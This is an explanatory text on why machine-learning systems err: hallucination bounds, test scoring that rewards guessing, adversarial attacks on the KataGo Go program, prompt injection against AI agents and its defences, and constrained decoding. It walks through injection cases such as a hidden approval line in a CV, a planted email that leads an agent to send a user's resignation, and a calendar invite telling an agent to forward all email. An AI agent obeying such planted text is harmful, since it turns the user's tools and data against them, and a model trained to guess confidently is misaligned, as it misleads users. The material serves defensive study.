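Suppose someone asks for the birthday of a person who is missing from the training text, and the model spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates, 364 of which are false. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects all of them. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half of the examples, so $\text{err}_{\text{IIV}}$ is 1/2. Since no date is above the threshold, $\delta$ is 0. The bound is $1 - 1/364$, or about 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is just above it.

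The bound is useful only if false statements far outnumber valid ones. A true-or-false question has one of each, so $|V|/|E|$ is 1 and the bound gives no information. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple-choice questions and apply it to an old kind of model that predicts each word from the previous two. Such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". The previous two words are "out of" in both sentences, so the model gives them the same completions and is wrong at least half of the time. The model's design causes this error, as with the perceptron and exclusive-or, and a model that uses the whole sentence can avoid it.

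### Calibration

The term $\delta$ measures one kind of *miscalibration*. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which they predict a 70% chance of rain. The condition here is weaker. It requires only that the statements to which the model gives a probability above a single threshold, $1/|E|$, make up the same share of its output as of the real text. A model can meet this condition without having learned anything, for example by giving every possible statement the same probability.

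Ordinary training tends to make $\delta$ small. Suppose that someone multiplies the probability of every statement in $A$ by a number $s$, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Apart from a constant, the model's average cross-entropy loss on the training distribution becomes

$$L(s) = -p(A)\log s + \log\bigl(s\,\hat p(A) + 1 - \hat p(A)\bigr).$$

At $s = 1$, the slope of this function is $\hat p(A) - p(A)$, which has magnitude $\delta$. If $\delta$ is not zero, a slightly larger or smaller $s$ would lower the loss. Training that can make such a simple adjustment will therefore keep reducing $\delta$, and as $\delta$ shrinks, the lower bound on false statements rises.

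Later training can make a model's confidence a poorer match for its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the two matched closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. The bound allows such a model to have a lower error rate, because the model's $\delta$ may be large.

### Facts that appear once

To turn the bound into a percentage, Kalai and colleagues need to know how often a question will concern a fact missing from the training data. They estimate this with a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Removing a random example from the training data leaves the remaining data without its fact only if that fact appeared exactly once. The share of examples whose fact appears once, the *singleton rate*, is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next example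 will concern a fact missing from the data.

If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20% of new questions drawn in the same way will be about people whose birthdays the model has never read. A calibrated base model will get nearly all of these wrong, so its error rate on birthday questions will be at least about 20%. The errors mostly concern people who are missing from the text, since the model can in principle remember a birthday it has read once.

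For $N$ training examples, the exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate and $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$. The 2 is there because each question has two valid replies, the true date and "I don't know". The third term allows for random variation in which examples the training data contain. With 100 million birthday statements, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 18.0%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model comes close to this limit, and in this example its error rate would be at most about 20.1%.

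Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* proved an earlier version of this result that did not include questions or the option of replying "I don't know".

The 20% figure depends on the questions coming from the same distribution as the training text. The error rate will be higher for users who mostly ask about obscure people and lower for those who ask about celebrities. More training text lowers the rate if it repeats known facts often enough, but it can also introduce new people whom it mentions only once.

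### The dispute over inevitability

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no language model can avoid hallucination, whatever its design or training data. They imagine a world in which every question has exactly one correct answer, which a computer program could in principle produce. They count a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, it gives a wrong answer to at least one question.

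The proof uses Cantor's diagonal argument. It numbers all the models, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and numbers all the questions. It then defines the correct answers so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the second model is wrong on the second question, and so on, which makes every model wrong at least once. To get infinitely many errors, it makes the correct answer to each question differ from the answers of all the models up to that number. The tenth model, for example, is then wrong on the tenth question and every later one.

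Xu and colleagues told Scientific American that for any model, there is a part of the real world it cannot learn (*AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*). Their proof gives little reason to expect errors about any particular part, such as birthdays or capital cities. It defines the correct answers in terms of the models' own answers, and people may never ask the questions the models get wrong.

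Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a simple program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, works out well-formed sums with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, so it never states a falsehood.

Both sides can be right because they count errors differently. Xu and colleagues allow only one correct output for each question, so "I don't know" is an error unless it is that output. Kalai and colleagues count it as a valid reply. A model can therefore avoid all false statements even if it cannot answer every question correctly. The database program is also consistent with Kalai and colleagues' lower bound on errors, because it is badly calibrated. It outputs "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in ordinary text, which makes $\delta$ large and the bound close to zero or negative.

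Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that every model fails on infinitely many inputs in the worst case. They also prove a stronger version, in which a single truth makes all models fail this way. But they point out that an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. For example, if the number 1 turns up half of the time, 2 a quarter, 3 an eighth and so on, the infinitely many numbers above 20 together turn up less than once in a million draws.

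One proof shows that enough training data can make the probability of a hallucination as low as anyone likes, provided that all the training answers are acceptable and the questions come from the same distribution as the training data. The proof uses a program that memorises every question and answer in its training data and gives an empty reply to any other question. Very long questions are rare, and with enough examples the program will have seen nearly all the shorter ones that people are likely to ask.

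The amount of data needed can be enormous, because it grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about $4 \times 10^{28}$ possible strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues want to use such a program to show that if hallucination is a problem in practice, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument. They do not propose to build it.

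This result proves only that errors can become rarer, since the average error can approach zero while the worst-case error remains 1. It is also compatible with the singleton bound. If the distribution of questions stays fixed while the training data grow without limit, facts that once appeared a single time appear repeatedly, and the singleton rate tends to zero. For any given amount of data, though, a calibrated base model still has a minimum error rate set by the facts it has not read.

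In *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, Wang, Shi and colleagues also offer a proof that hallucination is unavoidable for a model on its own, but they propose two "escape routes", one of which involves retrieval (looking things up in outside documents).

### Going beyond the training text

Even if calibration forces a base model to hallucinate, giving up calibration is not enough to stop it, as Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation*. They define *innovation* as giving any probability to statements absent from the training data. A calibrated model must innovate if some true statements are missing from that data, but many badly calibrated models innovate too.

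They assume that all the training statements are true, so a model that hallucinates must be innovating. To prove that innovation nearly always leads to hallucination, they need two more assumptions. True statements must be rare among all possible statements, and the training data must give no reason to think that one unseen statement is more likely to be true than another. Let $K$ be the largest possible number of true statements and $|U|$ the number of unseen ones. A model that innovates then hallucinates with a probability of at least

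$$1 - \frac{K}{|U|}.$$

This result is only about whether hallucinations exist. If a model makes an unseen statement once in a billion outputs, it very probably hallucinates in this sense, but its rate of hallucination is at most one in a billion. Das and Srivastava therefore prove a separate result about the rate. If $g(U)$ is the share of the model's output that consists of unseen statements and $g(H)$ is the share that is false, then with a probability of at least $1 - \eta$,

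$$g(H) \ge g(U)\left(1 - \frac{K}{\eta\,|U|}\right).$$

If at most one unseen statement in 1,000 is true and $\eta$ is 0.05, the expression in brackets is 0.98. If unseen statements make up 10% of the model's output, then with 95% probability at least 9.8% of its output is false.

This formula does not include the number of training examples. Under the same assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound weakened as the training data grew, which left open the possibility that enough text would end the errors. Das and Srivastava rule this out for any model that keeps making unseen statements at a fixed rate. More text can still reduce errors if it leads the model to make fewer unseen statements.

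The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true fits birthdays but not arithmetic. A calculator can correctly produce a sum that nobody has written down, because a rule separates true sums from false ones. Das and Srivastava also suggest that feedback on whether statements are true could reduce hallucination in a model that continues to innovate.

Das and Srivastava tested the link between innovation and hallucination on very simple models that predict each word from the previous few, trained on 2,350 customer reviews. The more often a model produced text that was not in the training data, the more often human and AI judges rejected its output. But the judges only had to decide whether the text could be a review, so the experiment measured whether the text made sense rather than whether it was true. They leave open whether the rates of new and rejected text stay so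 close in modern models.

### Fewer falsehoods or more answers

A model can avoid false statements about facts that follow no pattern by repeating only what it has read and otherwise declining to answer (*abstention*), but it then makes fewer true statements too. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game has the same tension between validity and breadth. For a model with imperfect knowledge, the balance depends on how confident it must be before it answers.

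Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It is 95% confident in its answers to 60 of them, 60% confident in another 20 and 10% confident in the last 20, and it is right at those rates. The table shows the results if it answers every question, or only those on which its confidence is above a given level. The last three columns show its score when a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 0, 1 or 3 points respectively.

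| The model answers | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score, penalty 0 | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 71 | 29 | 0 | 71 | 42 | −16 |
| Above 50% confidence | 69 | 11 | 20 | 69 | 58 | 36 |
| Above 75% confidence | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57 | 54 | 48 |

The most cautious policy removes 26 of the 29 wrong answers, but also 14 right ones. The model is equally confident of the 60 answers that remain, so it cannot remove the last three wrong ones without also removing the 57 right ones.

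Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. They argue that developers train their models to do well on such tests and so teach them to guess. In their view, adding a few tests for hallucination will not change this while the main tests continue to reward guessing.

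They propose that each question should state a confidence level $t$ and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $c$ then has an expected score of

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

This is above zero, the score for "I don't know", when $c(1-t) > (1-c)t$, which simplifies to $c > t$. Answering therefore improves the model's expected score only if its confidence is above $t$. The penalty is 1 point for $t = 0.5$, 3 points for $t = 0.75$ and 9 points for $t = 0.9$. In the table, the policy designed for each penalty scores highest under that penalty.

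Some school examinations have penalized wrong answers to discourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the size of the penalty because the right balance between answering and abstaining depends on how the model will be used. If the penalty is left unstated, a cautious model and one that guesses more often may each score best under some penalty, and developers will disagree about which penalty is fair.

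Such scoring rewards a model for expressing doubt, but it cannot prevent confident errors, such as those that Tan and colleagues' models repeated in every sample. Even if a model's confidence is well calibrated and it answers only when at least 90% confident, up to one in ten of its least certain answers would still be wrong. Search tools can supply missing facts, but Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing useful.

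### Error rates in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's published hallucination rates fell between 2025 and late 2026, but changes in the tests make the size of the fall hard to measure. When the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported a rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found that these figures changed to 2% and 9.4% later that day and were back to the originals by the next evening. A few percentage points is nearly as large as the 4.2% rate itself, and OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by that much depending on the exact version of the model and how the test is run.

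OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that probably overstates how often Astra makes errors in everyday use. The test uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models, and counts how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the reported one. OpenAI chose these conversations because they are especially likely to produce hallucinations, and warns that the results are not rates for ordinary use. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to Forlini that the card barely describes the test and does not give the number of questions. Without that number, nobody can work out the margin of error. With 1,000 questions, for example, a measured rate of 4.2% would be compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 5.5%.

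For 2025 there are at least two sets of figures. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025) repeats average hallucination rates that Mashable took from OpenAI's documentation. The news site Aigazine gives figures from the GPT-5.2 system card, for which an AI grader with web access checked replies to prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations:

| Measure | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
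|---|---|---|---|
| Average hallucination rate | 16.8% | 12.7% | 10.9% |
| Replies with at least one major error | 7.3% | 8.8% | 5.8% |
| Incorrect claims | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

A reply usually contains several claims, so the share of replies with an error is higher than the share of claims that are wrong. GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-5 on some measures and worse on others, but GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5 on all of them.

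These figures are hard to compare with the 2026 ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's hallucination rate was 12.2% and GPT-5.2's was 10.9%, but a harder test could easily explain the difference. The comparison between Astra and Sol is more reliable because OpenAI ran both on the same test, and Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's.

Tests that record abstentions separately from wrong answers show that a model can answer more questions correctly than its rivals and still guess too often. AA-Omniscience, run by the company Artificial Analysis, measures both how many questions a model answers correctly and how often it answers wrongly when it could have declined to answer. According to Aigazine, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered about 50% of the questions correctly, but its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly, was about 89%. Out of every 100 questions, it got about 50 right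 and 44 or 45 wrong, and declined to answer five or six. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest accuracy of all the models tested but ranked only 15th at avoiding wrong answers.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card, reports that the company's earlier Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of wrong answers, 12.1%, among the models compared on ECLeKTic. This test asks questions in 12 languages about facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. The model also answered 70.2% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions.

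Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, when it cannot look anything up. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. If that score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, no more than about half of the additional answers were right.

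## Errors that an opponent looks for

Most people who ask a model a factual question want the right answer. Some learners also face opponents who want them to fail and who look for inputs that cause errors. An opponent who finds such an input can use it repeatedly, so the average error rate on typical inputs no longer describes the risk.

Suppose a program fails on one input in a million, and always fails on the same inputs. An ordinary user will probably never see it fail. An opponent with a copy of the program can test inputs in private, and after three million random tries they have a 95% chance of having found a bad one. They can then reuse that input to make the program fail every time. The risk from this opponent depends on the worst-case error rate, which is 1. The average error rate only affects how long the search takes, and an opponent who learns from each attempt can search much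 faster than one who tries inputs at random.

### A Go program that lost to weak play

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, and each tries to surround more of it than the other. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a free Go program, is stronger than any human. Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, received a two-stone handicap and extra time in an official match against it in 2026, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026).

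KataGo's neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who will win. The network learned by playing against itself. A search program plays out the promising moves and runs the network on the positions that follow. The number of *visits* measures how much KataGo searches before a move, and more visits make it stronger.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a network solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could run KataGo's network to predict the replies, but it had no access to the weights. Their first attacker was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early and then passed too, which ended the game while the attacker had more points under the rules for computer Go.

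The researchers added a fixed rule that forbids KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result. The rule eliminated this way of losing without further training, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly. When both used search, KataGo with the rule won 461 of 1,000 games against KataGo without it.

A new attacker, trained against the protected version, found a different weakness. It leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. This *cyclic attack* won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the protected KataGo at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. Against the unprotected version, it still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which can take KataGo more than an hour per move. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before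 it lost the ring.

The attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied its games and then used the trick without a computer's help, winning more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program. The researcher won even after giving KataGo nine handicap stones. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

### A shortcut that fails on rings

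David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested a cause in a post under the name lightvector on an *Ars Technica* article about go. To judge whether a group of stones is safe, the network may follow the group in every direction and add up the empty points that protect it. This works if every path comes to an end. In a large ring, the path leads back to where it started, so the network would count the same points several times and rate the group as safer than it is.

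Wu called this an oversimplification, but it would explain why self-play did not remove the error. He estimated that the shortcut is right for more than 99.9% of the data from natural games. The shortcut and the correct method rarely differ, like the two comparison rules that differ only on ties, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn the correct method, which is harder.

### Three defences

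KataGo's developers began training against the cyclic attack in December 2022. They started 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even with KataGo limited to 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved network, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring.

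Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and also tested two other defences. They hoped Go would be an easy case, because the program is far stronger than humans, an attacker can only make legal moves, and a novice can easily learn to defend against the cyclic attack.

For the second defence, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker against KataGo and training KataGo against the attacker. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest attacker. For the third, they replaced KataGo's *convolutional* network with a transformer. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu had suggested that this design might encourage the faulty shortcut.

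Before any of these defences, the original attacker won 97% of games at 4,096 visits. The table shows what happened afterwards:

| Defence | Wins by earlier attackers | Wins by a newly trained cyclic attacker, 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Positions from the attack | 0% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few percent | 42% |
| Transformer network | 2.5% (at 512 visits) | 78% |

Further training raised the original attacker's win rate against KataGo's first defence from 0% to 92%, and took only 8% as much computation as the defence. A new attacker won 90% of games against the nine-round defence in one setting. The new attackers did better when KataGo searched less.

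The defences did make attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues also trained a new attacker against the nine-round defence without using any of the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The original attacker, by contrast, had quickly learned to beat undefended KataGo at high visit counts.

The transformer result shows that convolution is not the only possible cause of the error. *ResTNet* (2024) proposed a hybrid of convolutional and transformer designs, and Tseng and colleagues describe a hybrid of this kind as more robust but still vulnerable to cyclic positions. They suspect that self-play causes the error, since a program that plays only opponents like itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistake.

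### One attack or every attack of its kind

Whether training fixed KataGo's error depends on how the class of errors is defined. Training nearly eliminated losses to the attacker from 2022, with little downside, but it only reduced the broader error of misjudging large rings of stones. The new attackers used rings of other sizes or put different stones inside them. A human player would find these differences subtle and the attack no harder to stop, but KataGo's training on one kind of ring did not carry over well to the others.

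Tseng and colleagues also found a "gift" attack, which does not use rings. It exploits the Go rule against moves that repeat an earlier position. The attacker set up positions in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones as if it could take one back, but the rule blocked the recapture. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 visits, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network's input marks each move the rule forbids.

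In the nine-round defence, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways of finding varied attacks might eventually make it possible to train against enough of them. Their results neither support nor rule out this possibility, because the nine rounds produced only a few kinds of ring.

In March 2026, Wu said in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because its developers had added many more examples by hand. But he called the underlying problem unsolved. Fights between groups vary in the size of the ring, the empty points around each group and the number of groups involved, and the network can still misjudge some rare combinations. Humans can usually learn the idea from a few examples.

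KataGo has since adopted transformers too. AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, reports that the new network is significantly stronger and misreads fewer complicated fights. These improvements are in ordinary play, and the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained lost to the cyclic attack despite playing at a top human level. Only a new search for attacks could show whether the current network resists the cyclic attack.

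The same thing happened with a network that corrects errors in quantum computers. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained an attacker to find small changes to the input that made the network fail. Training the network on these attacks reduced successful attacks at its main weak point from 36,610 to 1,339, but also lowered its accuracy on normal inputs from about 96% to 94.5%. A newly trained attacker then found a different weak point, which accounted for most of its successful attacks.

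### How databases keep data apart from commands

Nobody has found a simple rule that stops the cyclic attack in Go, although the rule on passing stopped the first attack. Web developers have a simple rule that stops *SQL injection*, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases.

SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. Suppose a shop's website asks for a customer's name and looks up their orders. A programmer can write this in two ways:

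```
run("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
run("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = ?", name)
```

The first line pastes the name into the command, and the database parses the whole text as SQL. If a visitor types a quotation mark in the right place, the database treats it as the end of the name and whatever follows as part of the command. A visitor can use this to read or change other people's records.

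The second line is a *parameterised query*. The database receives the command with a question mark in place of the name, and receives the name separately. Because the command is already fixed, the database only compares whatever the visitor types with the names it has stored. An attacker will never find a name that runs as a command, however long they search.

This eliminates the error in every query that uses it, but a website with a hundred safe queries and one unsafe query can still be attacked. Many organisations had still not made the change in the 2010s, and The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims of SQL injection. Such attacks are now rare on websites because better methods have become the default.

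### Why a language model has no such boundary

In *prompt injection*, which looks similar, a language model wrongly obeys an instruction in the material it is reading. For example, a recruiter's software might put a CV in a prompt that tells a model to score it. If the candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV that tells the model to approve it, the model may do so. The danger is greater for an *agent*, a model that can use tools such as email or a web browser, because the hidden instruction can lead it to use them.

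In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that prompt injection may never be completely fixed. David C, its technical director for platforms research, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing it with SQL injection misleads developers. A database handles commands and data differently, and a parameterised query enforces that difference, but a language model handles everything in its prompt the same way, as text from which to predict the next token. Developers can mark some of the text as data or train the model to ignore instructions there, but the model has only learned to treat that text differently and may still follow the instructions in it.

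David C compares a language model to a *confused deputy*, a program that an attacker can trick into using permissions the attacker lacks. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He recommends reducing the chance and the impact of an attack, and not using a language model where the remaining risk is too high.

His argument applies to current models and doesn't prove that every future design must have the same flaw. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats the separation of instructions from data as an open research problem. Researchers haven't settled on a definition of that separation, and they don't know whether a practical model could provably satisfy one.

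Another difficulty is that a model often has to let the data affect what it does. Unlike a database looking up a name, a model summarising an email has to interpret the text. If the user asks it to "reply to my landlord and answer his questions", the landlord's questions are data that the model should act on. A model that ignored every request in an email could not do this task.

### Training against injections

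OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in the same month about an agent that operates a web browser for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to scams, which are unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

OpenAI's main defence resembles the nine rounds of training in Go. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker. The attacker proposes an injection, a simulator runs the browser agent on it, and the attacker revises its attempt based on everything the agent did. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks that worked. In one test, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply.

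OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the agent's private reasoning. It also found kinds of attack that the company's human testers had missed. Training against these attacks may well make attacks rarer and harder to carry out. But KataGo's case suggests that a low success rate for attacks already used in training is weak evidence that new ones will fail, and emails can vary in far more ways than moves in Go.

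Filters that look for injections have the same weakness, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective attacks now resemble the tricks that scammers use on people. To recognise one, a filter must detect a lie, often without the context it needs. In 2025, outside researchers reported one such attack on ChatGPT that worked in 50% of tests.

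### Measured success rates

An attacker's success rate depends heavily on what the agent is doing and how many attempts the attacker gets. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, even without additional safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without those safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without them and 57.1% with them.

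Attackers given 200 attempts succeeded in only 78.6% of cases, although 20 attempts would be enough to succeed 98% of the time if each had an independent 17.8% chance. This suggests that the model is easy to fool in some situations and resists repeated attempts in others. An average rate doesn't show this difference, and an attacker who can choose the situation will pick an easy one.

The coding result is much better, but it is not evidence that the errors were eliminated. By the 3/n rule, 200 attacks without a success are compatible with a true success rate of up to 1.5%, and that limit applies only to attacks like those in the test.

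Anthropic has since released stronger models, and it reports that one of them, Mythos 5, had the lowest attack success rate yet on a prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan. On safety tests for coding and computer use, however, Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Resistance to injection therefore does not improve on every test with each new model.

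### Putting the boundary around the model

Even if a model can't reliably separate instructions from data, the software around it can limit what an injected instruction can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes the general principle that once an agent has read text from an untrusted source, that text must have no way to trigger an action with harmful consequences.

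In one example, an agent has to find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to the accounts department. If a single model reads all the files and also controls the email, an instruction hidden in one file could make it send private documents to an attacker. A safer design runs a separate model on each file. This model has no tools and can only answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file can still be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it cannot affect how the agent treats the other files.

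Debenedetti and colleagues developed a more general design, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The model that plans the task writes a short computer program before anyone shows it untrusted text. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the program might be:

```
events = read_calendar(today)
summary = model("Turn this into a short schedule", events)
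send_email(to=boss, text=summary)
```

Ordinary software runs the program. The second line uses a separate model that reads the calendar but has no tools. Suppose someone sends the user a calendar invitation containing an instruction to forward all of the user's email. The instruction may cause the second model to write something strange in the summary, but that model cannot forward anything. The planning model never reads the invitation, and the program has no step for forwarding email.

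This protects the list of steps but not every value that the steps use. If the user asks the agent to reply to an address given in a document, an attacker who can edit the document can substitute their own address. CaMeL and similar systems therefore also check each action against fixed security rules, using labels that record where data came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a basic version in which each piece of data is labeled trusted or untrusted, and public or confidential. Anything computed from untrusted or confidential data gets the same label. A rule could then forbid the agent from sending confidential data to an untrusted address, however convincing the document is.

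The guarantee resembles that of a parameterised query, because it does not depend on how well a model recognises an attack. An attacker who completely controls the second model still cannot add a step to the program or get past a correctly written rule. But the guarantee covers less than it might seem to:

- The injected text can still change the contents of the schedule that the boss receives.
- An instruction in the user's own request can still mislead the planning model, for example if the user has pasted in text from a malicious website.
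- The user, the planning model and the tools must all be trustworthy, as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes of this family of designs.

### What the protection costs

These designs work by restricting what an agent can do. The program for the calendar task is easy to write in advance because every step is known from the request. If the user says "deal with whatever my landlord is asking for", nobody can write the steps before reading the landlord's email. The designer can limit the agent to a short list of permitted replies, have the user approve each action, or give up the guarantee and let the planning model read the email.

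Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this loss of generality. They think general-purpose agents that depend on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and recommend building agents for narrower tasks. Asking the user to approve actions keeps the agent more flexible, but it slows the work, and a tired user may approve something harmful.

David C mentions an even simpler rule, under which a model that reads someone's text is temporarily limited to that person's permissions. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do no more than the stranger could. The Record reports that the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit" what agents can do.

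OpenAI keeps its agents more general and tries to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. According to the company, most attacks on ChatGPT try to make it send private information from a conversation to someone else, and in most known cases the model refuses. When it doesn't, another program is designed to detect that the information is about to be sent. That program then either shows the user what ChatGPT would send and asks for permission, or blocks the transfer. This protects users only if the program recognises the information and, when it asks for permission, the user notices that something is wrong.

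## Errors blocked by a rule outside the learner

Software around a language model can stop an injected instruction from doing harm even when the model follows it. The same approach works for mistakes that no attacker is trying to cause. If a program can recognise an error, it can block that error every time, however often the model makes it.

### Blocking malformed text

Programs often exchange data as JSON, a text format that puts pairs of names and values inside brackets. Suppose a shop uses a language model to turn customers' emails into orders. The shop's software requires a single field called `mugs` that holds a whole number, as in `{"mugs":3}`. A description of the required fields and their types is called a *schema*. When a customer asks for three mugs, the model might write `{"mugs":"three"}` or begin with "Sure, here is the order", and the software can't process either.

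Training can make these mistakes rarer, but constrained decoding rules them out. A program first converts the schema into a *grammar*, a set of rules for what may come next at each point in the text. It then repeats four steps:

1. It uses the text so far to find the current position in the grammar.
2. It lists every token that could come next and still leave a way to finish correctly.
3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.
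4. It draws one of the remaining tokens and adds it to the text.

If $p_i$ is the model's probability for token $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a forbidden one, the new probability is

$$p'_i = \frac{m_i\,p_i}{\sum_j m_j\,p_j}.$$

The table follows the order for three mugs, with invented probabilities. For simplicity, it treats `{"mugs":` as one token.

| Text so far | Allowed next | Model's probabilities | After masking |
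|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{"mugs":` | `{"mugs":` 70%, `Sure` 30% | `{"mugs":` 100% |
| `{"mugs":` | A digit | `3` 57%, `2` 3%, `"three"` 40% | `3` 95%, `2` 5% |
| `{"mugs":3` | A digit or `}` | `}` 89%, `0` 1%, `mugs` 10% | `}` 98.9%, `0` 1.1% |

After the closing bracket, the grammar allows only the marker that ends the text.

Real schemas often put lists inside lists. McKay reports in *OpenAI Launches Structured Outputs, Slashes Prices for GPT-4o* that OpenAI's version of the method converts schemas into context-free grammars, which can describe such nesting. A program can enforce the nesting by keeping a list of open brackets and allowing a closing bracket only if it matches the last one. Hahn proved that transformers with hard attention cannot match brackets in strings of every length, but here ordinary code does the matching, so the model doesn't have to.

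OpenAI released this feature in 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reports that in a test on complex schemas, a GPT-4o model using the feature matched every schema, while an older GPT-4 model without it matched fewer than 40%. These figures don't show how much of the gain came from blocking tokens, because the models differed and OpenAI had also trained the newer one to understand complicated schemas. Willison points out in a blog post about the release that OpenAI's earlier JSON mode usually produced valid JSON but did not guarantee it. Open-source tools such as llama.cpp could already guarantee valid JSON from open-weight models by restricting the choice of tokens.

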